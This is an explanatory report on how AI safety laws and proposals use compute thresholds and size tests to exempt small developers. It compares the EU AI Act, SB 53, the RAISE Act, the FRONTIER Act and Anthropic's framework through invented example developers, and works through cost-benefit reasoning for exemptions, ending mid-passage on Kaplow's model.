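# Exempting small developers from AI safety rules: compute thresholds, fairness and effectiveness

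## What does a compute threshold excuse a small developer from?

AI safety laws require companies that build powerful AI models to test them, secure them and report on their dangers. Most of these laws apply only to some developers, usually based on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law covers a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 and requires transparency and incident reporting, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Training on that scale costs millions of dollars, so most startups, universities and lone researchers fall below the thresholds and are exempt.

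### Counting the computation

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as one multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to a different quantity, a chip's speed in operations per second.

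For most large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. In the forward pass through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many, or four, because each layer needs two calculations, one for its own corrections and one to pass back to the layer before it.

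Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63% of the European threshold of 10^25 operations and about 6% of the Californian threshold of 10^26. The developer could train the same model on nearly 24 trillion tokens before reaching the European threshold, and on about 238 trillion before reaching the Californian one.

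The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula and a second method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. On Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed, an assumption used in the guidelines' examples, the 70-billion-parameter run would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or just over ten weeks on 2,000 chips. Developers may use any method if they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. For this run, 30% more would be 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. If the estimate were 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be on either side of it.

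Regulators can also choose which compute to count. The European Commission wants the cumulative total, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of private synthetic data, even discarded samples. It excludes failed experiments and safety tests. It also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one (distillation), so a small developer that distils a large company's model counts only its own compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the main large run. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% more compute, and that measuring every fine-tuned version again would burden many more people for little gain.

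### Why lawmakers chose compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, but by then the idea had spread.

Much of a compute threshold's appeal is that developers can apply it before training starts, which they need to do if a regulator wants safeguards in place during training. They can estimate the compute in advance because they settle the model's size and the amount of data when they budget the run. Tests of what a model can do come later, once the developer has spent the money. An outsider could also check a developer's compute figure afterwards without seeing the model's design, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures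 that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

Compute also roughly tracks capability. Research on scaling laws has found that a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. Compute tracks risk less closely. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute correlates with lower error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation is loose, and they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Some specialised models are dangerous at a small fraction of the compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when its users set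 it to look for poisons.

For small developers, the link between compute and cost matters most. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter run costs around $4.4 million. A high threshold therefore singles out well-funded developers without anyone having to inspect their accounts. But by the figures they cite, the computing power a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold covers poorer developers over time.

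Since lawmakers set the first thresholds, developers have also found other ways to use compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that differs from pre-training, and to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while producing an answer. Both have become more important relative to pre-training, so pre-training compute alone is a poorer guide than it was. *Beyond Training* (2026) still accepts thresholds as a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but not as a way to govern what happens to a model afterwards.

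Heim and Koessler, early defenders of compute thresholds, wanted them to serve only as an initial filter that identifies models deserving closer examination. Most precautions would then depend on the results. A developer below the threshold skips that examination, so unless it tests the model voluntarily, nobody finds out whether the model should have been exempt.

### The duties above the line

Laws and proposals differ in what they attach to the threshold. These are the main duties at stake:

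- A safety framework is a written plan that ties precautions to capabilities. The company has to decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what protection each level of ability calls for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all adopted plans of this type, often called responsible scaling policies.
- Testing means running the model through standard evaluations and having people attack it on purpose (red-teaming), then documenting the results. For some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the company needs testers with rare expertise.
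- A transparency report tells the public what the model is, how the developer tested it and what risks came to light. A company that has done the testing already holds most of the material.
- An audit lets outsiders check the company's claims. In the version that Brundage and colleagues propose, independent experts see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff.
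- Incident reporting obliges the company to keep track of serious failures and to tell the authorities promptly, along with any steps it has taken to put things right.
- Security of model weights means protecting the trained parameters from theft, since whoever copies them has the model. The company has to secure the machines and buildings as well as the files.

Some of these duties are harder for a small firm to meet than others. A firm of ten people can write a report in a few weeks, but it can't easily maintain a security team or undergo an audit. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, concede that small startups might give up on launching products if they can't undergo even a light one. They add that the burden of an audit depends on the standards the auditors apply.

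An exempt developer still has legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats most models above 10^23 FLOP that generate language or images as "general-purpose". Their providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the model is far below 10^25. The 70-billion-parameter model falls in this band, so its developer escapes only the further duties that the Act attaches to "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on the scale of the whole European market. Those duties are to evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, and provide cybersecurity for the model and its hardware. Ordinary liability and criminal law apply to developers of any size, and Heim and Koessler argue that they should never depend on compute.

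So the threshold excuses a developer from looking for large-scale dangers and guarding against them. The duties that still apply to exempt developers are called baseline duties.

### Four kinds of exemption

The AI Act contains four kinds of exemption. The simplest is being out of scope. By default, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP does not count as posing systemic risk, so its provider has no systemic-risk duties and does not need to apply for an exemption. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

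Another kind of exemption removes only some duties. Under the European Commission's reading, a developer that releases a model free of charge under a truly free and open-source licence does not have to keep technical documentation for authorities or supply documentation to downstream companies. It must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not apply if the model counts as posing systemic risk.

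A delay postpones a duty without reducing it. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring a general-purpose model into compliance if they put it on the European market before 2 August 2025. For later models, the duties applied immediately.

A developer can also ask for an individual waiver. A provider whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notice that the model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If it refuses, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a failed request doesn't delay them. For audits, Brundage and colleagues mention a faster variant in which technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions as cases come in, though they warn that some imprecision would remain.

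For a regulator, waivers, delays and scope exclusions differ most in the records they leave. A developer seeking a waiver submits an application with evidence, and a delay has an end date. A developer that is out of scope may never send the regulator anything, and most small developers are exempt in this way.

The four exemptions depend on the compute used to develop a model, its licence, its release date and its capabilities, not on the size of the company. A very large firm can therefore qualify for any of them.

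### What "small" means

A developer can be small in at least three senses. Its models may have taken little compute to train. It may have few staff, little revenue or a small budget. Or it may have a small share of the market, with few people using its products.

Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue trains the 70-billion-parameter model and builds it into a phone that 100 million Europeans use every month. Meanwhile, a thirty-person startup funded by investors trains a model at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, for about $84 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, and has no customers yet. A compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would exempt the large company and bind the startup. A threshold based on users or revenue would do the opposite. Heim and Koessler cite the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act as a comparable filter. It places extra duties on online platforms with at least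 45 million monthly users in the Union.

The figures are invented, but the mismatch does occur. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that DeepMind, which belongs to Google, trained its protein-structure model AlphaFold with minimal compute compared with frontier language models.

Even "small model" is ambiguous, because people often use it to mean few parameters, and a model with fewer parameters can use more training compute if it trains on more data. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 600 million parameters that trained on 36 trillion tokens and used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another of their examples has 3.8 billion parameters but trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens and used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Only the first is above the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

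The different senses of "small" support different excuses. A startup that cannot pay for an audit is making a claim about the company, which may be true even if its model is dangerous. The giant would be making a claim about its model. Whichever claim a law accepts, the exemption has to be justified for the developer who gets it and fair to everyone else, including competitors who still pay for safeguards and people who live with the risk. It also has to be limited enough for the rules to work, because a hundred exemptions could each be reasonable and together leave the law no longer covering the danger it was meant for.

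## Whom do current laws and bills exempt?

Six main texts set or propose exemptions for AI developers. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are law, and Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill before the US House of Representatives, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is a set of proposals from one of the largest AI companies. All six would cover the largest developers and spare university laboratories the heaviest duties. They differ on the developers in between, most of all on a laboratory with billions of dollars to spend and no revenue.

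Two earlier measures influenced current laws and bills. Executive Order 14110 applied its threshold of 10^26 operations to companies of any size and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

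### The six regimes compared

| Regime and status, December 2026 | Compute line | Size test | Main duties above the lines | What remains below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force, amended 2026 | 10^25 | None, though smaller firms get some concessions | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | From 10^23: documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary |
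| California SB 53: in force | Above 10^26 | Over $500M yearly revenue, for the upper tier | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks | Above 10^26 but under $500M: transparency and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended: takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Over $500M yearly revenue, for the upper tier | As in California, plus registration with a state office | As in California, but universities doing academic research are exempt |
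| Illinois SB 315: FRONTIER's sponsors list it as a state statute | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework | Probably as in California |
| FRONTIER Act: introduced July 2026, not law | Above 10^26 | Two upper tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration; for the top tier, continuous outside assessment | Above 10^26 but under the money tests: transparency and incident reports |
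| Anthropic's framework: a proposal, June 2026 | Above 10^25 | Over $500M yearly AI revenue, or over $1B yearly AI research spending | Safety framework, risk reports, outside evaluation, security programme, incident reports | Nothing |

The European Union has no size test for its systemic-risk duties, but it makes concessions to smaller firms. The AI Act first gave them to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and at most €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, extended several of them to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Such a firm can keep simpler technical documentation for a high-risk AI system, meaning one used for a sensitive purpose such as hiring or credit scoring, and faces a lower ceiling on some fines. The Act's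 preamble also calls for simpler ways of complying for small providers of general-purpose models. None of these concessions changes the 10^25 threshold, so a startup with twenty employees and a model above it has systemic-risk duties, just as Google does.

California defines two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is a frontier developer. The developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so a small firm doesn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's very large model. A large frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, according to the copy of the state's code hosted by Counsel Stack.

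SB 53's backers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). For the same reason, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and exempted foundation models (general models that developers adapt to many uses) below the compute threshold. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations therefore moved from the upper tier to the lower one before the law passed. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so companies in the lower tier do not face them.

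New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act that covered developers based on training cost, then amended it to follow California's definitions. The amended law is stricter than California's in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, against 15 days in California for most incidents. The law also exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. That exemption has little effect now, since few universities could pay for a training run above 10^26 operations. It would matter if one did, because a large research university can take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and a revenue test that counts all income could place it in the upper tier with the AI companies.

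The evidence for Illinois is less direct. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups the state's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as part of an emerging consensus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes recent state laws as sharing a 10^26 compute threshold and similar definitions of a large frontier developer. If SB 315 fits that description, it exempts the same developers as California's law.

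Anthropic's framework differs from the American laws in two ways. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, the same as Europe's. Its size test also applies to every duty, so a developer that doesn't meet it has no duties under the framework, however much compute it has used. A developer meets the test if it has more than $500 million a year in revenue derived from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because the revenue criterion counts only AI revenue, a carmaker with $50 billion in sales, little AI revenue and $300 million in AI research spending would be exempt at any level of compute. In California, it would enter the upper tier as soon as it trained a model above 10^26.

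### FRONTIER's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It has three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* defines as follows:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. There is no test of revenue or spending. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.
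- A large frontier developer also has gross revenue above $50 million, plus at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an independent audit every year, register with the Commerce Department, and report catastrophic risks from its models, including models it uses only internally.
- A very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion, plus at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. It must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", or IVO, which assesses its safety work continuously and can see unredacted records at any time.

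Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of all the tiers below it. The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill.

Trahan's office and the commentary both join the two money tests with "plus", which means a developer has to pass both to move up a tier. If the bill used "or" instead, it would regulate a different set of companies. A sponsor's summary doesn't bind a court, so the definition in the bill would settle any dispute.

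The summary is less clear about the period over which revenue counts. It describes both tests as measured "over the preceding 36 months", while the commentary applies the 36 months only to spending. A company with steady revenue of $20 million a year would exceed the $50 million line if revenue is counted over three years, since it would total $60 million, but would be well below the line if revenue is counted annually.

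The spending figures cover three years, so $1 billion is about $333 million a year, a third of the annual figure in Anthropic's framework, and $10 billion is about $3.3 billion a year. Both tests include affiliates, so a company can't avoid a tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

The bill's sponsors have presented it as sparing small firms. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", not startups, and ties coverage to large investments in AI research. That is accurate for the upper two tiers, but the lowest tier would cover any startup that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, however little it earned. His description still mostly holds in practice because few startups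 can now afford that much compute, not because the bill protects small companies as such.

FRONTIER may also cover firms that build on other companies' models. It counts the original training run together with any later "substantial modification", a term the Commerce Department would define by rule. Trahan's office doesn't mention California's condition that the developer itself must have used the compute. Without that condition, a ten-person company could become a frontier developer by substantially modifying an open model that someone else trained with 10^26 operations.

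FRONTIER would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. As Trahan's office describes it, the clause covers AI developers in general, not just those in the bill's three tiers. A developer that owed nothing under FRONTIER would then be exempt from such duties nationwide. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, laws that protect minors, and rules on how people use and deploy AI.

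### Four invented developers

The differences are easier to see with particular cases. The prices below are for rented chips, at Heim and Koessler's 2024 rates.

- Developer A is a university laboratory that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, for about $700,000.
- Developer B is a startup with $20 million in yearly revenue and $150 million in yearly AI spending. Its model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $21 million.
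- Developer C is a laboratory with no revenue and $2 billion in yearly AI spending. Its model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about $140 million.
- Developer D is an established company with $20 billion in yearly revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending. Its model takes 10^27 FLOP, or about $700 million.

| Regime | A: university | B: startup | C: no revenue | D: incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
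| EU AI Act, if the model is on the EU market | Baseline duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California SB 53 | Exempt | Exempt | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| New York RAISE Act | Exempt | Exempt | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| Illinois SB 315, if it follows California | Exempt | Exempt | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| FRONTIER Act | Exempt | Exempt | Lowest tier | Top tier |
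| Anthropic's framework | Exempt | Exempt | All duties | All duties |

None of the American duties in the table apply to the university, but some European ones may, because its model's 10^24 FLOP exceeds the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. If the university puts the model on the European market, the baseline duties apply, though open-source releases are exempt from some of them. The AI Act doesn't apply to models that a laboratory develops and uses solely for scientific research, so the university would not have these duties if it used the model only for that purpose.

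The startup's model used three times the European compute threshold and less than a third of the American one. The startup therefore has all the systemic-risk duties in Europe, although it may well count as a small enterprise under the AI Act, and it has no frontier duties in California, in New York or under FRONTIER. Anthropic's framework would also exempt it. The model meets that framework's compute threshold, but the startup meets neither part of the size test, with revenue at 4% of the required amount and spending at 15%.

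If the startup grew without training a larger model, the American laws would still exempt it. A company with $2 billion in AI revenue whose best model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train is below every 10^26 FLOP threshold, and a revenue test that applies only above that threshold wouldn't apply to it. Anthropic's framework and the AI Act would both cover it.

The regimes differ most in how they treat the laboratory with no revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover it on spending alone, because it spends $2 billion a year, twice the required amount. The laboratory would have to publish a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months, engage an outside evaluator, run a security programme against theft and insider threats, and certify its compliance every year. California and New York sort developers above 10^26 operations by revenue alone, so they put the laboratory in the lower tier,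 which has the lightest duties.

FRONTIER reaches nearly the same result in a different way. If the laboratory keeps up its spending for three years, it spends $6 billion, six times the threshold for a large frontier developer. But it stays in the lowest tier because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests, and it has no revenue. If the text used "or" instead of "plus", the laboratory would be a large frontier developer and would owe a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration. It would still fall short of the top tier, which has a spending threshold of $10 billion.

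FRONTIER grew out of a more lenient discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, and set the upper tier at $500 million. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a rich laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models and have no obligations, and welcomed FRONTIER as the fix. FRONTIER solves only part of the problem, because such a laboratory would have to meet transparency requirements and report incidents, but the revenue test would still keep it out of the tiers that involve auditors.

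Many of the remaining duties apply only if the laboratory releases a model, and a company with no revenue may well be using its models only internally, to do research or to build better models. SB 53 and FRONTIER require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. FRONTIER requires only developers in its large tier to register and to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act's duties for model providers apply only if the model reaches the European market. Under these regimes, a laboratory could therefore spend $2 billion a year on a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house and have only one main frontier duty, which is to report a critical safety incident in America if one occurs and its staff notice. Anthropic's framework is the exception, because its duties apply to developing a model.

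FRONTIER would still let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's model, including such a laboratory's, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could cover internal use. The bill defines this risk as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Violating a suspension order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day. But the Secretary needs evidence, and the bill's main source of it is the IVO, which must refer an imminent risk within 72 hours. Only the very large developers have to retain an IVO, so this power is of limited use against such a laboratory until something has already gone wrong or an employee comes forward.

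The established company is in the highest tier under every regime, so it is clearly not exempt, but its obligations vary. California requires a published framework and risk assessments but no independent audit, while FRONTIER would add both a yearly audit and continuous outside assessment. The public debate has mostly been about this kind of developer.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

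In October 2026 that debate turned to small developers. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, and the company confirmed it the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security programme. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model only if the model was about to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

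David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the bill the next day for covering companies that were too small. In an X post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. According to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), published by EconoTimes, a minor financial news site, he argued on 30 November that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals.

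He is right about the distance. Developer B is a startup whose model is well above 10^25, and nobody would place it at the frontier in late 2026. Whether the draft would cover it depends on whether the draft kept the size test from the June framework. With the test, the startup would need 25 times its present revenue, or nearly seven times its present spending, before it had any obligations. Without it, a single training run above 10^25 would be enough for the draft to cover the startup.

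The published accounts don't settle whether the draft bill keeps the framework's size test. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework, as Mother Jones reports in *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Both statements suggest that the size test survived, since it is half of the framework's definition of who is covered. But the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes the $500 million and $1 billion figures to the framework and gives no such figures for the bill. The draft does depart from the framework elsewhere. Under the framework, Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a regime at least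 as strong as the framework's strongest measures, but several critics thought the draft overrode them in exchange for much weaker rules.

Sacks's objection is therefore unproven for today's startups. It would be wrong if the draft kept the size test and largely right if the draft dropped it. Because he said "eventually", he may have meant only that successful startups will one day pass $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Some surely will, but they would no longer count as small under the framework. His objection applies better to the EU's AI Act, which already uses a 10^25 compute threshold with no size test.

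Most of the other critics thought the draft too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with FRONTIER because it would let evaluators certify themselves, without standards or a licence, and would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, and predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The weak rules for evaluators would thus make audits less useful, but for any startup the bill covered, they would also reduce the compliance burden that worries Sacks.

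Anthropic's public reply addressed the safety advocates. Cimino identified four main criticisms, about overriding state law, blocking models, the level of risk that allows the government to act, and whether the draft took account of the summer's safety incidents. The compute threshold wasn't among them, and Cimino neither answered nor conceded Sacks's point about the size test. His statement appears with a hostile commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October the company had said it would revise the draft. Cimino specifically promised to rework the language on state law.

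Sacks's remarks of 30 November followed a new essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. These duties would be heavier than those in the October draft, so it would matter more which developers had to meet them.

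Congress had passed neither FRONTIER nor a version of Anthropic's draft by the start of December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) find it unclear what form the Democrats' AI legislation will take and think the states may move faster. FRONTIER lapses if it hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and could reconsider the word "plus".

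## Why exempt small developers, and how should smallness be measured?

David Sacks argues that well-funded laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals, which is the usual economic argument for exempting small firms. The argument depends on how much of the compliance cost is fixed, meaning that it stays the same however much business a firm does. In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), the law professor Steven Bradford imagines a rule requiring shoemakers to limit how high basketball players can jump, so that they land more safely. Every shoemaker has to find out what the rule requires and redesign its shoes, which costs about the same whether it sells a thousand pairs or a million. Only the cost of the extra material in each pair grows with sales.

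Many AI safety duties also have fixed costs. A developer has to read the law, write a safety framework, prepare tests for dangerous capabilities and secure the machines that hold the model's weights, however few customers it has. If this work cost $3 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 15% of revenue at the $20 million startup in the earlier comparison and 0.015% at the $20 billion incumbent. Large companies may also do the work more cheaply because they can hire specialists, while in a small firm the owner often has to do it.

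Most studies of older kinds of regulation find that small firms pay more, relative to their size, to comply. In one that Bradford cites, Crain and Hopkins estimated that firms with fewer than twenty employees spent $6,975 per employee to comply with federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, by Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, used nearly five decades of American data and also found that small firms seem to cope worse when their industry faces more rules.

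Not every study finds that compliance weighs most heavily on the smallest firms. A 1986 study of pollution controls by the economists William Brock and David Evans found no substantial economies of scale in compliance. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites Trebbi and Zhang's finding that compliance takes a growing share of labour costs as firms approach about 500 employees and a shrinking share above that size. Existing exemptions may explain both results. If the smallest firms are already excused from many rules, their low costs don't show what they would pay without the exemptions.

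### Who estimates the cost

Cost estimates also depend on who makes them. Bradford warns that an agency that wants to adopt a rule has a political incentive to underestimate its cost, and that firms that answer surveys have an incentive to overestimate it. He gives the example of a laundry company with 350 employees whose vice-president told a Senate committee that regulatory paperwork cost about $210,000 a year, or $600 per employee. The claim may be true, but the company stood to gain from lighter rules.

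The same caution applies to AI. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that "steep compliance costs" would divert startups' money from building products and make the market more concentrated. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in the kind of company they want to exempt. They don't estimate the costs, so their argument supports some relief for startups but doesn't show how much, or where to set the threshold.

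Fixed costs can also fall when many firms share them. Bradford mentions outside firms that sell small employers a standard pension plan, which is cheaper than designing one from scratch. A shared set of safety tests could lower costs for AI startups in the same way. Sharing would do less to reduce security costs, since each developer has its own machines and staff to protect.

The other economic argument for exemptions is that regulators have limited time. An AI regulator may be unable to hire more experts even if it has the money, and an expert who spends a month on a startup's safety framework can't spend that month on a frontier laboratory's. Supervising the startup then allows harm that the expert would have prevented at the laboratory. Comparisons of spending leave out this harm. One estimate that Bradford cites, for example, puts the yearly cost of federal enforcement at $18.8 billion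 and that of compliance at $758 billion.

### The cost and harm rule

These costs lead to a simple rule for exemptions. A regulator should exempt a developer when compliance and supervision together cost more than the expected harm they prevent:

C + S > B

C is the developer's cost of compliance, S is the cost of supervising the developer, and B is the expected harm that the duties prevent, all measured per year. B equals the damage an incident would do multiplied by how much the duties reduce its probability.

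Suppose two companies each have thirty employees, $10 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. One translates documents and the other designs proteins for drug makers. A serious incident at either would cause $1 billion in damage, and the safety rules would halve the probability of such an incident. Compliance costs each company $1.5 million a year, and supervision costs the regulator another $300,000.

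| Per year | Translation company | Protein company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious incident without the duties | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected harm without the duties | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Expected harm the duties prevent | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| Compliance and supervision | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Result of the rule | Exempt | Regulate |

The companies are identical by every common measure of size, so a size test has to treat them alike. Regulating both would cost $3.6 million and prevent $2.55 million in harm, a net loss of about $1 million. Exempting both would avoid that loss, but regulating only the protein company would produce a net gain of $700,000. Examining the two companies to tell them apart would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than $350,000 each.

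The rule requires more precise risk estimates than anyone is likely to have. The protein company should be regulated if its yearly chance of an incident is above about 1 in 278 and exempt if it is lower, but few people would claim to know whether the risk of a rare disaster is 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The translation company is an easier case because its risk would have to be 36 times higher to justify the cost of the duties.

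Exemptions also have costs. In another article from the same year, Bradford (2004) argues that the rule is necessary but not sufficient. Someone has to define who is exempt and enforce the boundary, and firms will rearrange their affairs to qualify. An exemption is efficient only if C + S is greater than B plus these costs. For the translation company, these costs could reach $1.75 million a year before the exemption stopped being worthwhile.

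Judging companies one at a time would be less blunt than a size test, but it demands a lot of the regulator. *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* (Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues) models a regulator that can excuse individual polluters from an otherwise inflexible rule. It finds that such exemptions can improve welfare by shifting the clean-up to firms that can do it more cheaply, but the result assumes a benevolent regulator with full information. An AI regulator that had never examined the protein company would have no reason to treat it differently from the translator.

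### How an exemption changes the firms it covers

So far the calculation has taken each firm as it is. But duties can also make a firm shrink or close, and exemptions can make it produce more or less. Suppose the protein company earns $1 million a year before any duties. Faced with a compliance bill of $1.5 million, it closes. Society loses the $1 million but avoids the full $5 million in expected harm, a gain of $4 million, compared with $700,000 if the company had stayed open and complied. (This counts profit as the company's whole value. If patients gained far more from its work than drug makers paid, closing it could be a loss.)

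Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, builds these reactions into a model. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and legal scholar, assumes the following:
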